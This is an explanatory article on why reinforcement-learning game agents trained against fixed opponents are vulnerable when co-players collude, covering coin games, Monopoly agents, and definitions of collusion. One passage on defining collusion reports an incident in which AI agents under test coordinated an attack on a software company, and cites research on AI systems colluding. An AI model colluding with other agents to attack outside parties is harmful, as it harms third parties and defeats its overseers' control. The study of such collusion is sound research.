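# Collusion and coalitions against game-playing agents trained on fixed opponents

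## Fixed opponents, novelty and collusion

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves to score as well as it can. Many such agents learn by trial and error over a very large number of games (reinforcement learning), and they need opponents to train against. The simplest choice is a fixed opponent, a program whose way of playing stays the same throughout training. The agent then becomes good at beating those particular programs. In a game for three or more, however, two of the other players may later begin to work together. An agent that has only met players acting separately has no experience of this, even though the rules have not changed. Researchers have proposed, calculated or observed versions of this problem in Monopoly, poker, Diplomacy and simulated markets.

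### A coin game for three

A simple coin game can introduce the terms. Ann, Ben and the agent each hide a coin, heads or tails up, and then all three reveal their coins at the same time. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays each of the other players $1. If all three match, nobody pays.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Suppose that Ann and Ben, the agent's co-players, each independently show heads 80% of the time. If the agent shows heads, it is the odd one out only when both of them show tails, which happens in 4% of rounds and costs it $2. In 32% of rounds exactly one of them shows tails, and the agent gains $1. The agent earns an average of 24 cents a round by showing heads, and would lose an average of 96 cents by showing tails. "Always heads" is therefore its best response, the policy that earns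 the most against these co-player policies.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, others lose. Two players would have completely opposed interests, but with three, Ann and Ben can both profit at the agent's expense. Monopoly is similar. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, call it "approximately zero-sum", since only one player can win.

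A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. If all three always show heads, anyone who switches to tails pays $2, so this is an equilibrium. "Everyone always shows tails" is another, and so is "everyone tosses the coin fairly". An agent trained by self-play, that is, with copies of itself as co-players, could settle on any of them. Seat an agent that has settled on heads with two players who have settled on tails, and it pays $2 every round. (In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy protects its owner against whatever the opponent does; beyond two players that guarantee goes.)

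### How fixed co-players become part of the agent's world

The best-understood methods in reinforcement learning are for problems with a single decision-maker. These problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A stochastic game has several players, and the next state depends on all of their actions. Fixing the co-players' policies turns a stochastic game into a Markov decision process for the remaining player.

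Let the state be the money in the agent's purse. The rules give the next state exactly once all three coins are on the table. The agent controls only one of them, but it faces co-players whose probabilities do not change, so it can average over what they might show. Take each combination of co-player actions, multiply its probability by the game's own transition probability for that combination, and add up:

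$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \;=\; \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state, $a_i$ the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else, $\pi_{-i}$ the co-players' joint policy and $P$ the transition probability set by the rules. For an agent that shows heads, the sum gives a 64% chance that the purse stays the same, a 32% chance that it grows by $1 and a 4% chance that it shrinks by $2. Averaging over the co-players' actions in the same way gives the expected reward. The resulting description no longer mentions Ann and Ben, and the game looks like a slot machine with two levers.

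*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states this as a general proposition and adds that any single-agent learning method is sound in the reduced problem. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) notes that there is also always a best response that involves no randomness. This is convenient for training but also causes trouble. An agent that has learnt "always heads" has no reason to hedge against opponents who make heads a bad choice, because it never meets them in training.

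A fixed policy can still respond to other players. For example, Ben might always show whatever Ann showed last time. The reduction still works if the state also records what the co-players remember. If the agent cannot see those memories, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* classes its problem as partially observable, meaning that part of the state is hidden.

In the formula, the rules determine $P$ and the co-players determine $\pi_{-i}$, but the agent experiences only the combination, so a new $\pi_{-i}$ changes its environment just as a new rule would. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise notes that when several agents learn together, each agent's transition probabilities shift as the others' policies shift, even if the underlying game stays the same. During training, this invalidates the usual convergence proof for Q-learning, a standard method that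 estimates the long-run value of each action. After training, the agent has stopped learning, so if its co-players change, it keeps a policy fitted to the old ones. How much weight to give results obtained this way is an open question outside board games too. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a work on pricing algorithms, cautions that treating the other players as part of the environment strongly affects how to interpret the results, because it generally assumes that their policies are fixed.

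### Why a coalition differs from two strong opponents

When players act independently, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the players' individual probabilities. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) writes the joint policy of an agent's opponents as such a product, and the 64%, 32% and 4% above come from the same multiplication. The reduction does not require the joint policy to be a product, however. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a joint policy so that it can be any distribution over combinations of actions, and most such distributions are not products.

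Now let Ann and Ben agree beforehand on a sequence of heads and tails, 80% of it heads, and both follow it.

| | Ann and Ben separate | Ann and Ben coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | 80% | 80% |
| Ben shows heads | 80% | 80% |
| Both show heads | 64% | 80% |
| They differ | 32% | 0% |
| Both show tails | 4% | 20% |
| Agent's average, always showing heads | +$0.24 | −$0.40 |

Ann's and Ben's actions each look ordinary on their own, and only the correlation between their actions has changed. Learning cannot stop the agent's losses, because even its best response, which is still heads, loses money (tails would now lose $1.60 a round).

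In a cruder change, Ann and Ben both switch to permanent tails. The agent now loses $2 a round, the worst result the game allows. Its vulnerability, meaning how far its payoff can fall below the training value when co-players change their policies, is $2.24. But the agent could get back to zero by noticing the change and switching to tails. So a fall in score after two players start to coordinate may mean that the agent's policy is out of date, or that the game has become worse for any player in the agent's seat, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

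A larger and more varied set of training opponents may not help if the trainer picks each opponent separately. Opponents who choose their coins independently in each round will never produce the right-hand column of the table, however many of them the agent meets. Some coalitions don't need this round-by-round correlation, because two policies can work together without it, as when one player in a trading game always sells cheaply to one particular other player. A pool of opponents could contain both policies, but if each makes up 1% of the pool and the trainer fills the two seats independently, the pair appears in a given seating about once in 10,000 games, so the agent gains little by preparing for it.

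Players who respond to the same visible events will show some correlation over a whole game even without any agreement between them, so an agent trained with responsive opponents has already encountered some correlated play. But it has probably not encountered correlation that depends on something it cannot see.

### Collusion as a kind of novelty

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to study agents that face unexpected situations. Kejriwal and Thomas report that the programme's original call defined a situation as novel if it breaks an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of its environment. The call counted other agents and their interactions as part of that environment. An agent in the programme must react as soon as the novelty appears, without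 stopping to retrain.

A designer who trains an agent against three fixed programs may never write down "no two players will cooperate", but the assumption is implicit because the agent's policy is only right if it holds. A coalition could also be seen as ordinary play, since Kejriwal and Thomas describe the unchanged game as one that varies through chance and through other agents' decisions, and cooperating is one such decision. The SAIL-ON definition resolves this by making novelty relative to the agent, so an alliance is novel to an agent whose model excludes it but not to one that has already met many.

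A working group within the programme sorted novelties into eight levels. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, by Doctor, Task and colleagues, sets out these levels. The coin-game illustrations in the right-hand column below do not come from that paper.

| Level | What is new | In the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things with no will of their own | A coin with two heads |
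| 2. Agents | Entities that act with a purpose | A newcomer with unlimited money takes Ben's seat |
| 3. Actions | The behaviour of an outside agent | Ann begins to sit out some rounds |
| 4. Relations | Static properties linking several entities | Ann and Ben now sit where each can see the other's coin |
| 5. Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several entities | Ann and Ben begin to match their coins |
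| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | The odd one out pays $3 to each |
| 7. Goals | What outside agents are trying to achieve | Ben wants Ann to win, whatever it costs him |
| 8. Events | Changes that no player brings about directly | A power cut ends the game early |

Collusion fits best at level 5 ("interactions"), since the pattern between players has changed. Players can coordinate without new goals. In the matched-coin scheme above, Ann and Ben each still want as much money as possible and have found a better way to get it. Collusion can look like level 7 ("goals") when one player makes a sacrifice for another. If Ben gives up money to help Ann, an onlooker may reasonably conclude that he wants something new, but it is hard to tell from the coins alone whether he has grown fond of her or expects half her winnings afterwards. Level 5 covers both the matched-coin scheme and the self-sacrificing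 case, while level 7 covers only the self-sacrificing case.

Collusion fits the novelty levels less well once they are defined formally. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) give a logical test for each level in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. (They use a January 2022 version of the list, in which level 6 had become "environments", and note that "hierarchy" is a historical label that implies no ranking.) A change passes their test for interaction novelty only if it alters the effects of some action on a property that links two or more entities. When Ann and Ben collude, showing heads has the same effects as before. The test for goal novelty requires a new way of calculating performance, and the scoring has not changed either. Collusion under unchanged rules therefore fails both tests, though it easily fits the informal wording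 of level 5. It fails because they locate novelty in the environment, independently of any agent's experience, and describe an action by its preconditions and effects, not by who will choose it and when. For an agent trained on fixed opponents, the other players' choices are what changed, and the definitions leave these out. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may disagree with their definitions, and that a designer's description of an environment can shift a novelty from one level to another.

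### What counts as collusion

Collusion has no agreed definition. In everyday use, it means a secret agreement. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it similarly, as two or more agents secretly coordinating, against the rules the system's designer intended, and benefiting at others' expense. Secrecy matters a great deal to a referee, who has to find the culprits, but less to the player who is losing. If Ann had announced the scheme and only the sequence had stayed private, the agent would still lose 40 cents a round.

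Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they define it more broadly, as undesirable cooperation between AI systems. Their definition includes systems that have no recognisable intent, and systems that share a goal from the start but were never meant to pursue it together. It leaves open who must find the cooperation undesirable, since the colluders themselves may welcome it. Other writers name a standard. In *Colosseum* (2026), a coalition colludes when it steers towards outcomes that conflict with the objective the designer gave the whole system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as jointly departing from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage over others.

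A third approach defines collusion only by who gains and who loses. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) leaves out secrecy and intention, on the ground that the harm is the same without them. A new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to an old one if at least two colluders each earn more under it and every victim earns less. It is strongly collusive if both joint policies are also Nash equilibria. The matched-coin scheme is weakly collusive because Ann and Ben each go from losing 12 cents a round to gaining 20, while the agent goes from gaining 24 to losing 40.

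For a strong case, suppose all three players toss fairly, and then Ann and Ben get a shared fair toss that the agent cannot see. They go from zero to 50 cents each and the agent to −$1, and nobody can do better by changing policy alone. (If Ann breaks ranks while the agent tosses fairly, she loses 50 cents a round on average.)

This approach is attractive for games because all of it can be computed, but the weak version is too broad. If Ann and Ben each work out, without communicating, that showing heads every time beats showing it 80% of the time, all three players break even. Ann and Ben have gained and the agent no longer makes its 24 cents, so this counts as collusion under the weak version, even though Ann and Ben have only stopped making mistakes.

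Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, raise other objections to the definition. It assumes known payoffs, which language models may not have in any coherent form; it gives each player a permanent role as colluder or victim; and it does not require communication. They also point to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated an attack on the software company Hugging Face. No agent was worse off, and the victim was outside the group. Their own definition requires communication followed by actions that an outside party judges harmful. Ideally, they would also require that the communication caused the actions, but they drop this condition because checking it means re-running events with a message removed.

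The objection that payoffs are unknown mostly doesn't apply to a game with a score. A simulator also makes it easy to re-run events, so the causal condition that Rose and colleagues had to give up can be used there. Under that condition, Ann and Ben would not count as colluding when they merely improve.

Writers commonly distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not. If two shops keep their prices high because each has learnt that undercutting starts a price war, their collusion, if it is collusion, is tacit. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems, whose communication may look nothing like ours. They also point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. For example, two copies of a program started with the same random seed would make the same choice in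 every round of a coin-matching game without exchanging a signal. Rose and colleagues also blur the distinction, because they count observing another agent's past actions as communication.

Whether players may coordinate depends on the game. In poker, each player must play alone, and two who share information about their cards are cheating. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation among seven powers, players are supposed to make alliances, and one who refuses will usually do badly. "Coalition" is the neutral word for two or more players who coordinate for joint advantage. "Collusion" is best kept for coordination at others' expense where the rules or the designer expected the players to act separately. An agent trained on fixed opponents is vulnerable whether or not the rules allow coordination, because the averaging formula contains the co-players' probabilities but no term for whether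 they were allowed to agree on them.

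## Monopoly agents trained against three fixed players

In Monopoly, up to four players roll dice to move around a board of 40 squares. They can buy 28 of these squares from the bank, and whoever lands on another player's property pays rent. Most properties are streets, which are divided into eight colour groups. A player who owns a whole group has a monopoly and can build houses and hotels on it, which raise the rent steeply. The last solvent player wins. Players seldom complete a group through dice rolls alone, so they usually have to trade for the missing street, and the outcome depends heavily on who will sell what to whom.

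### Learning to beat three programs

In *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2021) trained agents for the full four-player game, including trades, which earlier attempts had left out. Every learner played against the same three fixed opponents, FP-A, FP-B and FP-C, which the researchers based on strategies that human players had used successfully in tournaments. All three prioritise completing a colour group. FP-A treats all properties alike, while FP-B and FP-C both favour railroads. FP-B also favours Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive streets, and FP-C favours the orange or the light blue group. The researchers treat the other players "as part of the environment", which reduces the game to a single-player problem, as in the coin game.

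The agent sees the board as a list of 240 numbers, which give each player's position, cash and jail status, and each property's owner, mortgage status and buildings, with a flag for properties in a monopoly. The list omits who traded with whom and on what terms. Adding the previous state to the list slowed training and left performance about the same. The agent chooses among 2,922 actions, and more than nine-tenths of these are trade offers, because an offer has to specify a player, a property and a price. Offers can only use cash prices of 75%, 100% or 125% of what the bank charges, which keeps the number of actions down.

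After each action, the reward is the agent's net worth divided by the combined net worth of the other players still in the game. Properties count for 1.5 times their price, or twice their price if they are in a monopoly.

Bonjour and colleagues used two learning methods. Double deep Q-learning (DDQN) estimates the long-run value of each action, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. DDQN agents also received a bonus of 10 for winning a game and a penalty of 10 for losing. PPO agents received no win bonus because its size had made little difference for them.

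Each method produced a standard agent, which learned every decision, and a hybrid agent, which had fixed rules for buying properties it landed on from the bank and for accepting trades. These decisions come up rarely, so an agent gets little practice at them. The hybrid buys a property if this completes a group and it can afford the price. Otherwise, it buys only if it has at least about $200 to spare. It accepts any trade that gives it another monopoly. If a trade would leave its number of monopolies unchanged, it accepts when what it receives has a higher list value than what it gives up. The hybrid learned everything else, including when to offer trades, build, mortgage, sell and pay to leave jail.

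| Agent | Training games | Win rate against FP-A, FP-B and FP-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDQN | 10,000 | 47.41% |
| Hybrid DDQN | 10,000 | 76.91% |
| Standard PPO | 2,000 | 69.95% |
| Hybrid PPO | 2,000 | 91.65% |

Each win rate comes from five runs of 2,000 games, with the order of play shuffled. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, so all four trained agents learned a lot. Hard-coding two decisions raised the win rate by more than 20 percentage points with either method. But the agents were tested against the same three opponents they trained against, so even the 91.65% win rate might not predict how well that agent would do against other opponents. *Multi-agent game domain* (Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues, 2023) used the same arrangement of one learner and three fixed-policy agents to apply a formal theory of novelty to Monopoly.

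### GNOME, a simulator that changes the game

GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments) is the Monopoly simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas built for SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme on novelty. An agent submitted by an outside team plays against three hand-written programs, which use established strategies reasonably well and do not adapt.

The agent then plays a series of games, which Kejriwal and Thomas call a tournament. The first few follow the normal rules, and from some point on, every game contains the same novelty. In a tournament of 40 games, for example, the novelty might arrive in game 10. The developers don't know when it will arrive or what it will be. The evaluators record the agent's win ratio, the fraction of games it wins, before and after the change. They also record it near the end of the tournament, because an agent may need a few games to adjust. The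 agent must also send a yes-or-no signal once it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators repeat the tournament several times for each novelty, since a few dozen games of Monopoly involve a lot of luck.

In SAIL-ON, a team can build agents or design the environments that test them, but not both, according to The Conversation's *Embrace the unexpected*. An agent may use only its prior model of the game and what any player could observe, including the other players' actions. Kejriwal and Thomas also rely on some good faith, since an agent could cheat by looking for traces of the novelty in the software.

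The evaluators drew on about 45 to 50 novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas do not list them but give examples of the kind. The game may have up to five dice, or each tax square may cover five spaces. Boardwalk may turn lime green, which makes it a colour group of one, so its owner can build there at once. An agent that understood why colour groups matter would rush to buy it.

In all these examples, GNOME changes the rules but not the other three players. In terms of the averaging formula for the coin game, it changes the transition probabilities $P$ and leaves the co-players' policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed, whereas a coalition would change $\pi_{-i}$ and leave $P$ fixed.

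### Agents that adapt

A team from Arizona State and Tufts universities had the best results on most measures in one round of evaluations. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looks one move ahead and scores the resulting position. The score is the sum of the value of its property, the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns, the same over the next five laps of the board, and what it could earn from its most promising colour group. The agent halves a group's value for each street still missing from it. It rules out any move that would leave it too little cash for an unlucky card, or at risk of bankruptcy from the highest rent it could face in the next round. When it notices a change, such as to the dice or a rent, it puts the new value into these formulas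 and continues playing.

Before any novelty was introduced, the agent won 76.48% of its games against three copies of a baseline program, and the next best team's agent won 63.61%. After a novelty, the top agent's results depended on what had changed.

| What changed | Detected (easy, medium, hard) | Win rate afterwards (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Class: new types of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
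| Attribute: a rent or a mortgage rate, for example | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation: positions or colour groups of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

How well the agent detected novelties had little to do with how well it coped with them. It won more often than before when facing hard representation novelties, though it detected only a third of them. It detected nearly half of the hard class novelties, but its win rate dropped to 29%, below the best competitor's 43%.

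A later version of the agent played 500 tournaments with more than 50 hidden novelties. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment*, report average win rates of 55% after class novelties, 75% after attribute novelties and 78% after representation novelties. In their own tests, the agent won 75% to 82% of its games with its novelty-handling component on and 68% to 73% with it off. So a strong player can ignore many changes to Monopoly and still beat the same weak opponents. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the novelties hardly mattered, and the comparison doesn't show what stronger or better-organised opponents would do.

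### The same agent in different company

Bonjour and colleagues also tested the hybrid DDQN agent with a standard DDQN agent in FP-A's seat, and the hybrid's win rate fell from 76.91% to 56.86%. The standard agent won only 13.87% of the games, about 6 points more than FP-A had won from that seat. Most of the hybrid's lost wins went to FP-B, which rose from 8.71% to 14.59%, and FP-C, which rose from 6.92% to 14.68%. Both ran the same code as before, so replacing one player was enough to produce scores that, on their own, could be mistaken for evidence of collusion between them.

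When all four learning agents played each other, the hybrid PPO agent won 69.06% of the games and the hybrid DDQN agent won 28.56%. The standard PPO agent won only 1.48%, although it had won 69.95% of its games against the fixed programs.

Copies of the same program can also hinder each other. Kejriwal and Thomas found that H2, the better of GNOME's two main hand-written programs, can do worse on average when a second H2 is playing, and that weaker players then do better. They do not explain why, but the two copies may compete for the same properties and block each other. Something similar happened when they recoloured almost the whole board and left only Boardwalk and Park Place as a separate pair. If two players owned one each, both usually tried to trade for the other street and neither would give up its own, so the game tended to never end.

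In a special test, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ran two copies of the Arizona State and Tufts agent with a baseline agent. The copies won 40.75% and 39.43% of the games, or about 80% together, slightly more than the 76.48% that one copy had won against three baselines. Each copy's own rate was much lower, but only one player can win a game of Monopoly, so two equally strong players can win at most half the games each.

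None of this is evidence of collusion. Colluders gain at someone else's expense, but a pair of H2s can lose to weaker players. If the two Arizona State and Tufts copies had colluded against the rest of the table, one would expect each baseline player to win less often than the 8% or so it won in the original games. In the special test the baseline side won about 20%, which is 20% for one baseline player or 10% each for two. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not make clear whether the table had three players or four, and with three, everyone's share would go up anyway. Neither program was instructed to favour copies of itself.

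Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) report a similar case in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*. Two copies of their own agent played against one of the fixed-policy programs and a hybrid learner built to Bonjour and colleagues' design. The copies won 43.65% and 42.43% of the games, about 86% in total, and the hybrid learner won 12.13%. The simplest explanation is still that both copies played well.

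In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) used the GNOME software to test a reinforcement-learning agent against three identical co-players. The agent won an average of 6,943 games in 10,000. They are unusually explicit that the co-players are not biased against the agent, in the sense that none of their decisions hurt only the learner. They then changed the rules but kept the same players. Raising the payment for passing Go from $200 to $1,000 cut the agent's win rate by about 20%. Allowing owners to collect rent only while they are in jail cut it by more than 99%. These large effects all come from games in which every player competes with every other.

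### A colluding trade

The following hypothetical example uses the prices and rents of the standard US board and Hasbro's standard rules. Under those rules, players may sell each other property at any agreed price as long as its colour group has no buildings, but they may not lend each other money.

Ann owns two of the three orange streets, St. James Place and New York Avenue, and has $1,100 in cash. Ben owns the third, Tennessee Avenue, which cost him $180. The agent has $650 and owns only the three pink streets. Its token is on Just Visiting, a few spaces before the orange group. A fourth player is in the game but plays no part in what follows.

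If Ben is playing for himself, he keeps Tennessee Avenue. While he holds it, Ann cannot build on the orange streets, and the rent on each is at most $16. He might swap it for a street that completed a group of his own, but Ann has none to offer. If Ann and Ben are partners, he sells her Tennessee Avenue for $135, three-quarters of the price he paid. Ann then spends $900 of her remaining $965 on nine houses, three on each street.

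| Street | Roll that takes the agent there | Probability | Rent before the sale | Rent with three houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. James Place | 6 | 5/36 | $14 | $550 |
| Tennessee Avenue | 8 | 5/36 | $14 | $550 |
| New York Avenue | 9 | 4/36 | $16 | $600 |
| Average over all rolls | | | $5.67 | $219.44 |

The agent has a 39% chance of landing on one of these streets on its next roll. The sale increases the average orange rent the agent will pay on that roll almost 40-fold (this ignores the squares where players draw cards). Every move was legal, and no rule has changed.

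Before it rolls, the agent has to decide whether to spend $600 of its $650 on six houses for its pink streets. With orange rents at $14 to $16, this is a reasonable investment. But if Ann and Ben make their trade after it builds, and it lands on New York Avenue, it owes $600 and has $50. It can sell the houses back at half price for $300 and mortgage the three streets for $220. That brings it to $570, so it is bankrupt. It would survive on either of the other two orange streets, with $20 and no houses. If it had kept its $650, it could have paid any of the three rents in cash.

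The order of play in Bonjour and colleagues' simulator would help the partners. A player first finishes its own trading and building, and then the others may trade and build before that player rolls the dice. Ann and Ben can therefore wait until the agent has spent its money. (The simulator can limit the number of rounds in this phase, which might leave Ann too few moves to put up all nine houses.)

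An agent trained with players who trade only for their own benefit can learn that a group split between two others is dangerous when each has something the other needs, and fairly safe otherwise. This is correct for those players. The agent's estimate of how much cash it needs is an average over what happened in training, where Ben would have kept his street. After the sale, the agent can see the monopoly and the houses and may well respond sensibly, for instance by saving cash from then on, but it has already spent cash on building.

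The sale also changes the agent's reward only slightly. Under Bonjour and colleagues' formula, the three orange streets count for $840 before the sale and $1,120 after it. The $135 only moves from one co-player to another, and the houses are worth what Ann paid, so the co-players' combined worth rises by $280. If they had $6,000 between them, the agent's reward for that step would be about 4.5% lower. The agent could still learn the danger from the rents it pays later, but only if such sales happen during training.

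They might happen by accident. The hybrid agent's hard-coded rule for accepting trades compares list values and checks its own monopolies, but ignores what the buyer gains. In Ben's seat, the hybrid would refuse $135 for Tennessee Avenue, which is $45 below the list price, but it would accept $225 and give Ann her monopoly. If the fixed programs follow the same rule, an agent trained against them has probably encountered a few trades that gave away a monopoly this way, so it may be less naive than the agent in the example. But it would not have faced partners who wait until it is short of money.

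Ben gets a bad deal from the sale, since he will have to pay Ann's rents too. But Ann can pay him back. If he lands on Tennessee Avenue and owes her $550 in rent, she can then buy his cheapest street for $550. Hasbro's ban on loans does not prevent this, because this is a sale.

### Has anyone tested it?

In *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), an article from USC Viterbi, his university's engineering school, Kejriwal mentioned incentives for teamwork as one possible change to Monopoly, early in the project. Kejriwal and Thomas later gave collusion as an example of the interaction novelties they were still implementing, and hoped it would bring the simulated game closer to the one people play for fun. Their article appeared in 2025, but it describes a demonstration from late 2020 as recent, so the plan probably dates from about 2021.

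SAIL-ON later tested interaction novelties. Thai and colleagues report an evaluation of at least 600 tournaments, with more than 20 novelties in each of three categories: actions, interactions and relations. Their agent detected all the interaction novelties and raised no false alarms. In tournaments with the hardest interaction novelties, its win rate fell from about 79% before the novelty was introduced to about 74% afterward. Thai and colleagues give a loan from one player to another as an example of an interaction novelty, but do not mention collusion. The evaluators kept the actual novelties secret, so collusion could have been among them, but there is no known published SAIL-ON result on colluding Monopoly players.

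A loan is also much easier to detect than a colluding sale. The agent that Thai and colleagues built keeps a model of which actions exist, when a player can take them and what they do. It reports a novelty when it sees an unknown action, or when the board does not end up as the model predicts. A loan is a new action, so the agent would report it. Ben's sale of Tennessee Avenue is an ordinary trade, and the street and the money change hands as the model predicts, so the agent would not report it. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not explicitly model its opponents' strategies in order to notice when they change, and they consider predicting other agents' behaviour the area with the most room for improvement.

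## Three-player games small enough to solve by hand

Monopoly is too large for anyone to calculate exactly how much two partners could take from an agent. In a game with a handful of actions, the calculation takes a few lines and shows why a policy that is safe against one opponent may not be safe against two.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

Suppose that only Ann and the agent play. Each shows a coin, and the agent wins $1 if the coins differ and pays $1 if they match. By tossing its coin fairly, the agent breaks even on average whatever Ann does, even if she knows its policy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, extends this to every finite zero-sum game for two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give it as the reason why such games are comparatively easy to analyse. In symbols:

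$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; \min_{\sigma}\,\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\sigma$ is the opponent's, and $u$ is the agent's average payoff. On the left, the agent commits to a policy first and the opponent picks the reply that hurts the agent most. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so the agent loses nothing by committing first. This shared quantity is called the value of the game.

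This matters for training because a trained agent's policy is fixed before its opponents choose theirs. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the resulting policy earns at least the game's value against any opponent, including opponents unlike those it trained with.

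When Ben rejoins the game, the odd one out again pays $1 to each of the others. If the agent commits to showing heads with probability $h$, Ann and Ben can both show tails, which costs it an average of $2h$ dollars a round, or both show heads, which costs it $2(1-h)$. The best it can do is toss fairly and lose an average of $1 a round. But if Ann and Ben have to commit first, each to a separate probability of heads, the agent can always at least break even by showing heads if their two probabilities add up to more than 1 and tails if they add up to less. So committing first can now cost the agent a dollar a round, even though the fair toss is an equilibrium policy that breaks even when everyone uses it.

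Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use the same game at half the stakes to criticise self-play from scratch, because the agent's later opponents may have settled on the other equilibrium. They therefore aim only for an equal share, meaning an average payoff no lower than the total divided by the number of players. They prove that an agent cannot guarantee this in the worst case unless its opponents all use the same policy, that policy changes slowly or not at all, and the agent models its opponents. When the opponents share one policy, the agent can copy it and, by symmetry, get an equal share. When their policies differ, no strategy secures an equal share in some games, even if the opponents randomise independently.

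### Offense-Defense

MacQueen and Wright illustrate the danger with a game they call Offense-Defense. The agent is player 0, Ann is player 1, and Ben is player 2. The agent either relaxes or defends. Ann and Ben each attack either the agent or each other.

Each pair of players has a separate contest, and a player's total payoff is the sum of their results in the two contests they play. An attack on the agent takes β from it if it is relaxed and nothing if it is defending. If Ann attacks Ben while he attacks the agent, she takes β from him, and the same holds with their roles swapped. If they attack each other, or both attack the agent, neither takes anything from the other.

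| Ann attacks | Ben attacks | Agent relaxes (agent, Ann, Ben) | Agent defends (agent, Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ann | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| the agent | Ann | −β, 0, β | 0, −β, β |
| Ben | the agent | −β, β, 0 | 0, β, −β |
| the agent | the agent | −2β, β, β | 0, 0, 0 |

The top row with a relaxed agent, (relax, attack 2, attack 1), where the numbers refer to players, is a Nash equilibrium. The agent gets zero whether it relaxes or defends. If Ann alone switches to attacking the agent, she takes β from it but loses β to Ben, so she gains nothing, and the same is true of Ben. But if both attack the agent and it stays relaxed, it loses 2β and they gain β each.

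The new arrangement is stable between Ann and Ben, but only barely. If Ann goes back to attacking Ben while he attacks the agent, she still gets β, so she neither gains nor loses by betraying him. The agent, however, would do better to defend, so this is not an equilibrium. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, the attack is weakly but not strongly collusive. It lasts only as long as the agent keeps its old policy, which an agent that has stopped learning will do.

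Unlike the coin game, this game has a safe action. Defending always yields zero and relaxing never yields more, so the agent could have avoided this loss by always defending. But while Ann and Ben attack each other, both actions yield zero, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer defending.

MacQueen and Wright give a formula for vulnerability. For player $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S'_{-i}) \;=\; u_i(s) \;-\; \min_{s'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i})$$

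where $s$ is the set of policies that came out of training, $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, and $S'_{-i}$ is the set of policies that its co-players might switch to. The agent keeps its own policy $s_i$ throughout. In Offense-Defense its payoff can fall from 0 to −2β, so its vulnerability is 2β. The choice of $S'_{-i}$ is up to the evaluator. It may contain every possible policy, or only those that other self-play runs could have produced.

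The definition assumes that the co-players cannot correlate their actions. In a one-shot game like Offense-Defense, this makes no difference to a fixed agent if $S'_{-i}$ contains every policy, because the worst that Ann and Ben can do to it is some pair of actions, and each can play one half of the pair. The assumption matters more when the agent can respond, because the partners then need to be unpredictable to the agent but not to each other. In a game from *Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024), for example, two players can hold the other to −2/3 a round only if they synchronise their choices. The assumption also matters when partners can tell each other about hidden cards, because with separate policies neither can use what only the other has seen.

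### When self-play is safe

Self-play has produced strong agents for some games with more than two players, including poker, so the danger must be greater in some games than in others. MacQueen and Wright look for the kind of game where it is small.

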